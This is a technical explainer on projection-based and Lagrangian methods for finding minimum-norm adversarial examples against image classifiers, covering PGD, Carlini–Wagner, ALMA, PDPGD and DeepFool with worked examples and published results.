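# Projection-based methods for finding minimum-norm adversarial examples

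## The problem of the smallest adversarial perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The alteration is called the perturbation and is written δ. A minimum-norm attack is an algorithm that looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier err on a given input. Researchers use the size of the perturbation it finds to measure robustness, because a classifier is fragile at an input if a tiny change is enough to fool it. Projection-based attacks are minimum-norm attacks that repeatedly move a point to the nearest point of some simple set, either a ball around the original input or a flat approximation of the surface where the classifier's answer changes.

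Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found such inputs for every network they studied. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%. Harmful directions are evidently rare, so random sampling will mostly miss them and an attacker has to find them by optimisation. The changes can also be very small on photographs. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) show a curly-coated retriever that a network classifies as a microwave after a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.7. Spread evenly over 299 ×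 299 pixels and three colours, this perturbation would change each value by about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

### Logits, margins and norms

A classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. For an image, the input x is the list of all its pixel values. The margin of an input is

m(x) = logit of the true class − highest logit among the other classes.

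The margin is a difference of logits that is positive when the network classifies an input correctly and negative when it makes an error. The inputs with zero margin form the decision boundary. The attack in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) is based on this margin. Other attacks use the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers are trained to minimise and which is high when the network gives the true class a low probability.

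An attacker may want one particular wrong class, which is how Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem. For measuring robustness, any wrong class counts, but aiming at a particular one can still help. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) run attacks towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes and accept any misclassification that results.

Which perturbation is smallest depends on the norm used to measure it, and four norms are in common use. The ℓ0 norm of δ is the number of components that change, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. A perturbation that is small in ℓ∞ may change every pixel of an image by a barely visible amount, while one that is small in ℓ0 may turn three pixels from black to white. The choice of norm affects whether a network is judged robust,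 because a network that resists one kind of change can be weak against another. None of the four norms matches human perception well. Rony and colleagues acknowledge this for the ℓ2 norm, which they use because it is common in computer vision and easy to differentiate.

The attacks also assume white-box access, a worst case in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which show how the margin or the loss would respond to a small change in each component of the input. A forward pass through the network gives the logits, and a backward pass gives the gradient. The computation an attack requires is usually measured in queries, with each forward or backward pass counting as one query.

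### Two ways to pose the problem

The minimum-norm problem, for an original input x and a norm ℓp, is:

minimise ‖δ‖p
subject to m(x + δ) ≤ 0, with every component of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The last requirement, the box constraint, keeps the result a valid image. The margin condition includes zero because otherwise any perturbation that crosses the boundary could be made slightly smaller, and the problem would have no exact solution. In practice, attacks step slightly past the boundary.

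The fixed-budget problem starts from a norm limit ε, the budget, which the evaluator sets beforehand:

minimise m(x + δ)
subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε, with every component of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Rony and colleagues compare the two problems, with the probability of the true class in place of the margin used here. In both versions, the norm and the classification swap roles, so the objective in one problem is the constraint in the other.

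That exchange greatly changes how hard the problem is. A limit on the norm restricts δ itself, so the allowed perturbations form a ball whose shape the attacker knows in advance. If a step leaves the ball, a quick calculation gives the nearest point inside it. The minimum-norm problem instead constrains the network's output, and no simple projection can enforce that constraint. A routine that projected onto it would take any input and return the nearest one that the network misclassifies. Calling that routine once on the original x would solve the whole problem, so projecting onto this constraint is exactly as hard as solving the problem.

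The set of misclassified inputs can have almost any shape, and the attacker learns about it one query at a time. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that finding the smallest adversarial perturbation is non-convex and, for any non-trivial classifier, NP-hard, so attacks on large networks are heuristics. The oldest workaround, used by Szegedy and colleagues and later by Carlini and Wagner in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), replaces the misclassification constraint with a penalty and minimizes it together with the size of the perturbation in one objective.

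### One run for every budget

Evaluators put up with the harder problem because its answer is more informative. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may use any perturbation up to the budget ε. Plotted against ε, it gives the robustness–perturbation curve. If δ*(x) is the smallest perturbation that works on x, the height of the curve at ε is simply

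ρ(ε) = share of test inputs with ‖δ*(x)‖p > ε.

One distance per input therefore determines the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget, without running the attack again for each budget. For example, if a network misclassifies one of five test images without any attack, that image's distance is 0. If the other four distances are 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 0.2, 40% at 0.6 and 20% at 1.

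A fixed-budget attack yields one point on the curve per run. To compare such attacks with minimum-norm ones, the benchmark *AttackBench* (2024) has to search for the smallest budget at which each attack succeeds. AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, also measures robust accuracy at only one budget per run, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for every network and interpolated linearly between the results.

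The rest of the curve matters if networks change rank as the budget changes, and they often do. A network that leads at the usual budget may lose its lead at a slightly larger one. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget away from the value that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses, 17 of 20 networks for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, moved by at least five places in the ranking.

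The norm of any adversarial perturbation that an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, so the measured curve lies on or above the true curve. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is. Fixed-budget attacks can also overestimate robustness, because they may fail to find an adversarial example within ε even when one exists.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard method for the fixed-budget problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the core of adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples produced along the way. The minimum-norm attacks that project onto a ball are modifications of it, so its steps are worth setting out:

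1. Start from δ = 0 or from a random point of the ball ‖δ‖p ≤ ε.
2. Run the network forward on x + δ to obtain the loss, then backward to obtain the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input. This costs two queries.
3. Add to δ a step of fixed length α in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If δ now lies outside the ball, replace it by the nearest point of the ball.
5. Clip every component of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
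6. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out.

The method increases the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss. The fastest direction in step 3 depends on the norm used to measure the step's length. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, give the three usual cases. Under ℓ∞, every component moves by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Under ℓ2, the step is g rescaled to length α. Under ℓ1, the whole step goes into the component with the largest gradient. This makes progress slow, so Maini and colleagues spread the step over 5 to 20 components instead. In all three cases, the step's length deliberately does not depend on the gradient's magnitude, because gradients at unperturbed inputs are typically too small to get an attack moving.

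Maini and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, a step of 0.003 and 40 iterations. The 40 iterations take 80 queries and allow a pixel to move a total distance of four times the budget. The older fast gradient sign method is a single iteration from δ = 0 with a step equal to the budget.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many local maxima of the loss, far apart but with very similar loss values. For the fixed-budget problem, it therefore hardly matters which maximum the attack reaches. But this result concerns the loss at a single budget, and it does not imply that local minima of the distance also have similar values. The norm of a PGD perturbation is also a poor guide to the norm of the smallest one, because a larger budget usually allows a higher loss, so the attack tends to use all of it.

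### Projecting onto a ball

Step 4 projects the perturbation onto the ball. PGD keeps the ball's radius fixed at the budget, whereas a minimum-norm attack can raise and lower it. The projection finds the nearest point in the ball by Euclidean distance, whichever norm defines the ball. The perturbation δ = (3, −1, 0.5) and a radius of 2 will illustrate how the four cases differ.

For the ℓ∞ ball, the projection clips each component to the range from −2 to 2. Only the first component exceeds 2, so the result is (2, −1, 0.5).

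Projection onto the ℓ2 ball shrinks δ without changing its direction. The length of δ is √10.25, about 3.20, so the projection multiplies every component by 2/3.20, giving about (1.87, −0.62, 0.31).

Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball takes more work. The procedure subtracts the same amount from every absolute value, sets any negative results to zero, and keeps the original signs. The amount to subtract, which can be found by sorting the absolute values, is the one that makes the results add up to the radius. Here the absolute values are 3, 1 and 0.5, and the radius is 2. Subtracting 1 leaves 2, 0 and 0, so the projection is (2, 0, 0), which lies 1.5 from δ in Euclidean distance. Shrinking δ in proportion would give (1.33, −0.44, 0.22), whose absolute values also add up to 2, but which lies 1.78 from δ. Projection onto an ℓ1 ball tends to set small components to zero, which is one reason why ℓ1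 attacks produce sparse perturbations.

The ℓ0 ball of radius 2 contains every vector with at most two non-zero components. The projection keeps the two components largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero, which gives (3, −1, 0). Unlike the other three balls, this one is not convex, and when two components tie for second largest in absolute value, the projection can be either of two equally near points.

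Clipping to the box afterwards, as in step 5, can only bring a component closer to its original value, so it never pushes δ back out of the ball. But the two operations together do not always give the nearest point that satisfies both constraints. For the ℓ1 norm, Scionis and colleagues project exactly onto the part of the ball that lies inside the box. Frank–Wolfe methods stay in the ball without projection by averaging the current perturbation with another point of the ball. In a December 2025 test, Korotkova and Katrutsa found that these methods lowered accuracy somewhat further than PGD under small ℓ1 budgets (*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*).

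### The distance to a hyperplane

The other kind of projection comes from a special case in which the minimum-norm problem has an exact solution. If the margin is linear, m(x) = w·x + b, with weights w and a constant b, and we ignore the box constraint, the decision boundary is a hyperplane (a straight line in two dimensions). The smallest adversarial perturbation is then the shortest vector from the input to that hyperplane.

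A perturbation reaches the hyperplane when w·(x + δ) + b = 0, or in other words when w·δ = −(w·x + b). Hölder's inequality limits how large w·δ can be for a δ of given size:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other. Putting the two statements together gives

‖δ‖p ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q.

No shorter perturbation can reach the hyperplane. One of exactly this length does reach it, namely the δ with components

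δᵢ = −(w·x + b) · sign(wᵢ) · |wᵢ|^(q−1) / (‖w‖q)^q,

so the right-hand side of the bound is the distance itself. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits the result to a 1997 paper by Melachrinoudis and states it for every p from 1 upwards.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the same formula geometrically, by growing a ball around x until it touches the hyperplane. The ball's radius is then the distance from x to the hyperplane. The formula also follows from a lemma in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020). Within a ball of radius r, a linear score can fall by at most r‖w‖q, so a positive score first reaches zero when r equals the score divided by ‖w‖q.

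The step depends on the norm. For ℓ2 it is −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖2², perpendicular to the hyperplane. For ℓ∞ every component with a non-zero weight moves by the same amount, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖1, in the direction that lowers the absolute value of the score. For ℓ1 only the component whose weight has the largest absolute value moves, by |w·x + b| divided by that value. With the margin 10 − 3u − 4v and the original point (0, 0), the ℓ2 step is (1.2, 1.6), of length 2, the ℓ∞ step is about (1.43, 1.43), and the ℓ1 step is (0, 2.5). All three end on the line 3u + 4v = 10. The ℓ0 norm has no dual in this sense, and without a box the problem would be trivial, because changing any one component with a non-zero weight would be enough.

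Near any given point x, a network's margin m is approximately linear, with its gradient in the role of w. The estimated distance to the boundary is then |m(x)| divided by the dual norm of that gradient. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is an attack that repeatedly linearizes the margin and projects onto the resulting hyperplane. Pintor and colleagues use the same ratio to choose the radius of a ball. The estimate is less reliable the more quickly the boundary curves away from its flat approximation.

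### A two-dimensional example

A curved boundary in two dimensions is enough to show most of what can happen, and it is simple enough to solve exactly. Let the input have two components, u and v, let the original point be (0, 0), and let the margin be

m(u, v) = 2 − u − v − v²,

with no box constraint. At the original point the margin is 2, so the classifier is right there. The decision boundary is the parabola u = 2 − v − v², which opens to the left and has the original point inside it.

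The squared ℓ2 distance from the original point to a point of the parabola is (2 − v − v²)² + v². Setting its derivative to zero gives the cubic equation 2v³ + 3v² − 2v − 2 = 0, which has three solutions. The first, v ≈ 0.889, gives the true minimum, at the point (0.320, 0.889) and distance 0.945. The second, v ≈ −1.74, gives a local minimum near (0.70, −1.74) at distance 1.88. The third, v ≈ −0.64, gives a local maximum at distance 2.32. An attack that reaches the boundary where v < −0.64 and then slides along it to shorten its perturbation will settle at the local minimum and report a distance almost twice the true one. The attack can't detect this error from the boundary near that point, because all neighbouring boundary points are farther away and the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, as it does at the true minimum.

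The nearest point is different in other norms. In the ℓ∞ norm it is (0.732, 0.732), at a distance of 0.732. In the ℓ1 norm it is (0, 1), at a distance of 1, with only one component changed.

The example also shows how the fixed-budget and minimum-norm problems differ. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.9, a fixed-budget attack must fail because the boundary is 0.945 away, and the evaluator records the input as robust. With a budget of 1, it can succeed. Suppose PGD starts at the original point and lowers the margin directly in steps of length 0.5. The first step leads to (0.35, 0.35), where the margin is still 1.17. The second leads to (0.61, 0.78), just across the boundary, with a margin of −0.007 and a distance of 0.99 from the original point. The third lands outside the ball at (0.79, 1.25), and the projection brings it back to (0.53, 0.85), where the margin is −0.10. Further iterations approach (0.33,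 0.95), where the margin is about −0.17 and the perturbation uses the full budget of 1. This point is the most confident error that the budget allows, but its perturbation is slightly longer than the one after two steps. A minimum-norm attack would instead have to shorten the perturbation to 0.945 after the second step.

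## Carlini–Wagner and the Lagrangian attacks: both goals in one objective

The oldest minimum-norm attacks minimise the sum of the perturbation's size and a misclassification penalty. They depend heavily on the constant that weighs one term against the other. Projection onto a ball of changing radius began as a way to avoid this constant, but a second group of attacks keeps the sum and adjusts the constant while the attack runs.

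### From L-BFGS to Carlini–Wagner

Szegedy and colleagues minimised c‖δ‖ plus the cross-entropy loss for a wrong target class. They used a box-constrained version of L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients. They repeated the optimisation for different values of c in a line search. This would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not convex.

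In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner moved the constant to the other term and replaced the loss. When any wrong class will do, their attack is

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + C · max(m(x + δ), −κ).

The parameter κ sets how confident the error must be, and is 0 when seeking the smallest perturbation. The second term is then C times the margin while the network is right and zero once it is wrong. Past the decision boundary, only the norm term remains, and it shrinks the perturbation. Cross-entropy has no such floor and keeps rewarding more confident errors. Carlini and Wagner always targeted a particular class, defining the margin for that class, and regarded the any-class version as a faster but often less accurate substitute for trying every class in turn.

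Carlini and Wagner chose the logit difference after testing seven candidates on 1,000 random cases from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. With a randomly chosen target class, it gave a mean ℓ2 distance of 3.47, against 4.35 for cross-entropy. The same difference computed from probabilities succeeded in only 44% of cases. A confident network's probabilities hardly change in response to small changes near the original image. Carlini and Wagner measured an average cross-entropy gradient of 2⁻²⁰ there and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so a constant large enough to start the search is hundreds of thousands of times too large by the time the search reaches that example. Logits change almost linearly along the path, so one constant can work throughout.

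For the box constraint, the attack optimises a new variable w in place of δ, with

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel stays between 0 and 1 whatever the value of w. The attacker can therefore use Adam without clipping, which can disturb the momentum that Adam carries from step to step. The change of variables made little difference to quality. Clipping after every step, with the same logit term, gave a mean distance of 3.41.

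Carlini and Wagner had to modify the ℓ2 attack for the other norms. The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm acts only on the largest component, so the optimisation can alternate between two large components without shrinking either much. They instead penalised every component above a threshold and lowered the threshold by a tenth after each success. For ℓ0, they ran the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributed least.

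The attack became known for defeating defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It succeeded on every image Carlini and Wagner tried. On MNIST with random targets, the mean ℓ2 distance rose only from 1.76 on the undistilled network to 2.2 on the distilled one.

### What the constant does

The two-dimensional example shows why C is hard to choose. The attack has to minimise

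u² + v² + C · max(2 − u − v − v², 0).

When the margin is positive and C is below 1, setting the derivatives to zero gives u = C/2 and v = C/(2(1 − C)). With C = 0.3, the minimum is at about (0.15, 0.21), where the margin is 1.59 and the point is still classified correctly. With C = 0.5, the margin is still 1. The minimum reaches the boundary when C is about 0.64, at (0.320, 0.889), which is the true nearest point.

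Raising C above 0.64 doesn't move the minimum, since going further would lengthen the perturbation and gain nothing. Any sufficiently large C is therefore correct in theory, but a large C causes trouble for gradient descent. Starting from the original point with a step size of 0.05 and C = 0.7, gradient descent takes 47 steps to cross the boundary and crosses at a distance of 0.954, close to the true minimum of 0.945. With C = 10 it needs only two steps, but it lands at (0.95, 1.45), a distance of 1.73. The norm term then shortens the perturbation by a tenth per step. After five more steps the distance is 1.02, the sixth step takes the point back across the boundary, and the seventh moves it out to 2.18. Carlini and Wagner saw the same pattern on MNIST, where the attack rarely succeeded with a constant below about 0.1 and always succeeded above 1, but with longer perturbations.

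The threshold also differs from image to image. At the nearest boundary point the pulls of the two terms cancel, so, leaving the box aside,

C = 2‖δ*‖₂ / ‖∇m‖₂,

where ∇m is the gradient of the margin at that point. In the example this is 1.89 / 2.95, or 0.64. A distant boundary calls for a larger constant, and a steep margin for a smaller one. The constant even depends on the units of the logits. Multiplying them all by 100 changes no classification but divides the required C by 100, and defensive distillation does roughly this: the mean sum of absolute logits was 5.8 on the ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one.

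Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST with nine search steps per image and recorded the best constant for each image. The constants ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger constants, as the formula would suggest for networks whose boundaries lie farther away.

No single constant works across such a range, so the attacker has to search for one. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest constant that worked, using 20 steps of binary search with 10,000 Adam iterations each, which comes to 400,000 queries for one image and one target. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. Much of the computation was a precaution, because Adam usually came within 5% of its final value in the first 1,000 iterations. Still, in tests by Rony, Hafemann and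 colleagues, the attack took over 35 hours on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, while their own projection-based attack took under ten minutes.

### Adjusting the weight during the run

The value 0.64 in the example is a Lagrange multiplier, and there are standard methods for estimating a multiplier while solving the problem. The weight on the classification term should rise while the network classifies the perturbed input correctly and fall once the network misclassifies it. The perturbation and the weight can then settle together in a single run.

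Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack called ALMA on this principle. It first divides the margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit, so that rescaling the logits has no effect. It then passes this scaled margin d through a penalty function with two parameters, the multiplier μ and a stiffness ρ:

P(d) = μd + μρd² + ρ²d³/6 when d ≥ 0,
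P(d) = μd / (1 − ρd) when d < 0.

The slope of P equals μ at the boundary. It is steeper where the network is right and flatter where it is wrong. One iteration runs as follows:

1. Run the network forward on x + δ and compute d.
2. Compute the slope of P at d, and move μ part of the way towards that slope (a tenth of the way in runs of 1,000 iterations).
3. Add P(d), with the new μ, to the size of δ. Run the network backward and take a step that lowers the sum.
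4. Clip x + δ to the box.
5. After every tenth iteration, multiply ρ by 1.2 if the attack has found no adversarial example yet and d has not fallen by at least 5%.

The example has no third logit, so we use the plain margin for d. We use the squared length for the size, and start at (0.5, 0.5) with μ = ρ = 1 and a step size of 0.1. The margin is 0.75 and the slope of P is 2.78, which raises μ to 1.18. The step then moves the point to (0.72, 1.05), well across the boundary, with a margin of −0.86 and a distance of 1.27. On the next iteration, the slope at the old multiplier is 0.34, so μ drops to 1.09. The classification term now has a tenth of its former weight, so the norm term outweighs it and the point moves back to (0.61, 0.93), which is still adversarial, at a distance of 1.12.

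A textbook augmented Lagrangian method minimises the sum almost completely before each update to the multiplier. Rony, Granger and colleagues found this too slow for an attack with a few hundred iterations, so they update the perturbation and the multiplier together. This causes instability, in which μ spikes and makes the perturbation larger. The partial move in step 2 is meant to damp these spikes. On one MNIST image, the damping reduced the norm of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

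### The primal-dual attacks and the proximal step

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, describe the same adjustment as a game between two players. One chooses the perturbation to minimise

λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ log(1 + eᵐ),

where the logarithm is a smooth stand-in for the misclassification constraint. The other sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which add up to 1, and looks only at whether the network is wrong. The plain version of the attack is PDGD, for primal-dual gradient descent.

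At the earlier point (0.5, 0.5), with both weights at 0.5 and the ℓ2 norm, the norm term pulls both components down equally, while the margin term pushes v up twice as hard as u. The two terms nearly cancel in u, so a gradient step of size 0.5 leads to (0.49, 0.66). This step is almost parallel to the v axis and heads towards the part of the boundary that contains the nearest point. The classifier still labels the new point correctly, so λ₂ has to grow. The update is multiplicative, which keeps the weights positive. If it multiplies λ₂ by 1.1, rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives λ₁ = 0.476 and λ₂ = 0.524. After a misclassification, λ₂ would shrink in the same way. Unlike ALMA's multiplier, which responds to the size of the margin, λ₂ responds only to whether the point is misclassified.

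Gradient steps suit the ℓ2 norm but not the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, which have kinks, and they are useless for ℓ0, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. PDPGD, where the extra P stands for "proximal", therefore takes its gradient step on the classification term alone. It then applies a proximal operator to the resulting point z, replacing it by the point y that minimises

w‖y‖ + ½‖y − z‖₂².

The weight w is the step size times λ₁/λ₂. The operator looks for a compromise between staying near z and having a small norm, and all four norms have a direct formula for it. Applied with w = 1 to the perturbation (3, −1, 0.5), it gives:

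| Norm | What the step removes | Result | Norm of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | a total of 1 from the largest components | (2, −1, 0.5) | 2 |
| ℓ2 | 1 from the length | (2.06, −0.69, 0.34) | 2.20 |
| ℓ1 | 1 from each absolute value, stopping at zero | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| ℓ0 | every component smaller than √2 in absolute value | (3, 0, 0) | 1 |

The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 results are the same points that ball projection gives for a radius of 2. Every proximal step is a ball projection, because the operator minimizes the sum, and any point nearer to z with the same or a smaller norm would have a lower sum. Projection attacks fix the radius in advance and remove as much as it requires, whereas PDPGD fixes the amount to remove, and the radius follows from that.

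For the three true norms, the proximal step also equals z minus the projection of z onto the dual-norm ball of radius w, an exact identity called the Moreau decomposition. The ℓ∞ step therefore needs an ℓ1 projection, which involves sorting but takes very little computation compared with a pass through the network. Matyasko and Chau add that proximal steps converge faster than ordinary gradient steps on functions with kinks, with an error that falls like 1/T after T iterations instead of 1/√T. Those rates are for convex problems, so they motivate using proximal steps on a neural network but don't guarantee faster convergence there.

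### The case for keeping one objective

The objection to C applies to a constant that stays fixed for a whole run. ALMA and the primal-dual attacks need no outer search, and each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as PGD. They also adapt the weight during the run, so an image that needs a weight of 0.0005 and one that needs 32 can be attacked with the same settings. The spread that Rony, Hafemann and colleagues measured is therefore a good argument against the Carlini–Wagner search, but not against combining the two goals in a weighted sum.

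Another advantage of the sum over projection is that the measure of size need not be a norm, since ALMA only has to differentiate it. Rony, Granger and colleagues ran ALMA with CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look, and with LPIPS, which compares two images by their features inside a neural network. Neither has a ball that is easy to project onto. With CIEDE2000, 1,000 iterations of ALMA reached a median perturbation size of 0.78 on CIFAR-10 and 0.63 on ImageNet. A Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to the same measure reached 0.93 and 1.39, using about six times as many queries. With LPIPS, the adapted attack did better than ALMA on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNet.

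However, these attacks replace the constant with other settings. ALMA has a starting multiplier, a stiffness with its own growth rule, a damping factor, and a first step size. The first step should be about a tenth of the expected distance, so the attacker needs a rough estimate of that distance in advance. Matyasko and Chau tried three learning rates for the perturbation and kept the best for each network. The multiplier also takes time to settle, which worsens results in short runs.

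### The original experiments

The results first published for these attacks are now dated, but they show where the approach was strong. Rony, Granger and colleagues tested ALMA on the whole MNIST test set with four networks, and on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with three networks per dataset. Some of the networks were adversarially trained. They reported medians, averaged over the networks with a geometric mean.

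On CIFAR-10, 1,000 iterations of ALMA found adversarial perturbations with a median ℓ2 norm of 0.38. The Carlini–Wagner attack reached 0.40 and used 78 times as many queries. On ImageNet, the medians were 0.35 for ALMA and 0.57 for Carlini–Wagner. Carlini–Wagner fooled one MNIST network, trained for provable robustness, on under 3% of images, while ALMA fooled it on every image.

The projection-based attacks were much more competitive with ALMA. On that same network, DDN, the attack from Rony, Hafemann and colleagues' earlier paper, found a median distance of 0.97, against 1.26 for ALMA. With only 100 iterations, DDN also did better over the four MNIST networks together, with 1.86 against 2.38. ALMA lost most clearly in ℓ1 on ImageNet, where its median was 12.10, against 7.58 for the Fast Minimum-Norm attack of Pintor and colleagues. Rony, Granger and colleagues point out that the Fast Minimum-Norm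 attack failed on about 6% of images while ALMA never failed. But their medians count a failure as an infinite distance, so the failures can only have raised the Fast Minimum-Norm attack's median.

Matyasko and Chau tested their attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. For each dataset, they attacked one ordinary and two adversarially trained networks, in four norms and at five budgets. Their attacks gave the lowest average robust accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and norm, with PGD slightly ahead in ℓ∞ on the reduced ImageNet. They also gave the shortest average perturbation in 35 of 36 comparisons. The exception was an ℓ1 comparison on the reduced ImageNet, where EAD, a relative of Carlini–Wagner for sparse perturbations, did better. The gains were largest for ℓ1 and ℓ0. On the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, the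 average ℓ1 distance was 2.32, compared with 3.48 for the best earlier result.

These totals are partly due to repeated runs. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Matyasko and Chau's main figures come from 100 random starts of 500 iterations each, or about 100,000 queries per image, while DDN ran once. On CIFAR-10 their ℓ2 attack took 10,054 seconds and DDN took 165. The fairest comparison is on the reduced ImageNet, where they also report a single start with 500 further iterations of refinement, for a total close to DDN's 1,000 iterations. Average robust accuracy in ℓ2 was then 32.1% for their attack and 32.9% for DDN, while Carlini–Wagner was much weaker at 42.3%. Most of the improvement over Carlini–Wagner therefore came from dropping the fixed constant, and the choice between an adaptive weight and a projection mattered much less. Both kinds of attack are still used, and the ℓ2 ensembles that Scionis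 and colleagues assembled in 2026 include ALMA and PDGD.

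## DeepFool and SuperDeepFool: projecting onto a linearised decision boundary

DeepFool replaces the decision boundary with a flat approximation, moves the input to the nearest point on that approximation, and repeats until the classification changes. The logits and their gradients determine the length of every step, so there is no weight or radius to tune. This makes DeepFool very fast, but its perturbations are often too long and point in the wrong direction. A later version, SuperDeepFool, corrects much of this with one extra projection.

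### Two classes

With two classes there is only one boundary, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues apply the formula for the distance to a hyperplane over and over:

1. Compute the margin m and its gradient g at the current point.
2. Add −m g / ‖g‖₂² to the current point. This is the shortest step to the hyperplane on which the linear approximation of the margin is zero.
3. If the classifier still gives the original answer, return to step 1.
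4. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02.

The last step is there because the updates can converge to the boundary without ever crossing it.

Steps 1 to 3 are a form of Newton's method, which finds a zero of a function by following its tangent to zero and repeating from there. With thousands of pixels, the linear approximation is zero at infinitely many points, and DeepFool takes the one nearest to the current point. This choice is greedy because it makes each step as short as possible, but the sum of the steps need not be the shortest route from the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may not converge to the smallest perturbation.

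In the two-dimensional example, the margin at the original point is 2 and its gradient is (−1, −1), so the first step leads to (1, 1), at a distance of 1.414. This point is well past the boundary, with a margin of −1, because the margin 2 − u − v − v² curves downwards and reaches zero sooner than its tangent does. DeepFool stops at (1, 1) because the classification has changed, and the final multiplication makes the perturbation slightly longer still.

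We can shorten this perturbation without changing its direction. If we move straight back from (1, 1) towards the original point, we meet the boundary at (0.732, 0.732), which is 1.035 from the original point. The true minimum distance is 0.945, so the error comes partly from overshooting the boundary and partly from moving in the wrong direction.

### Many classes

A network with ten classes has nine boundaries that the attack could cross. For each wrong class, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary by taking the gap between the original class's logit and that class's logit, and dividing it by the length of the gap's gradient. The attack steps to the nearest boundary, then recomputes all the distances at the new point. If the classifier is linear, the inputs assigned to the original class form a convex polyhedron, and a single step reaches its nearest face exactly.

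The nearest boundary need not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose the gap to one class is 1 and the gradient of that gap has length 1, while the gap to another is 2 and its gradient has length 4. The estimated distances are 1 and 0.5, so DeepFool moves toward the boundary of the class with the lower logit.

This comparison needs a separate backward pass for every class, or a thousand per step on ImageNet. The implementation described in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) therefore has a setting for the number of classes to test. It also limits the number of iterations and prevents vanishingly small updates. The implementation does not support attacks that target a chosen class.

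For other norms, DeepFool measures the gradient in the dual norm and takes the corresponding step. SparseFool later built on the same linearisation to change only a few pixels. DeepFool's projection ignores the box constraint. Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack includes this constraint in the projection and adds a bias towards the original input.

### The original experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks, two each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They divided the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation by the norm of the image and averaged the results. On one MNIST network, the average was 0.20 for DeepFool, 0.25 for the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, and 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method. On the deeper of the two CIFAR-10 networks, the average was 0.023 for DeepFool and 0.024 for L-BFGS, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and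 L-BFGS took more than 50. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations.

The fast gradient sign method did badly in DeepFool's comparison partly because every image was given the same step size. This was the smallest step that fooled the network on 90% of images, so most images received a larger perturbation than they needed. L-BFGS was a stronger competitor, and DeepFool's main advantage over it was speed. The comparison did not include the Carlini–Wagner attack, which did not exist yet.

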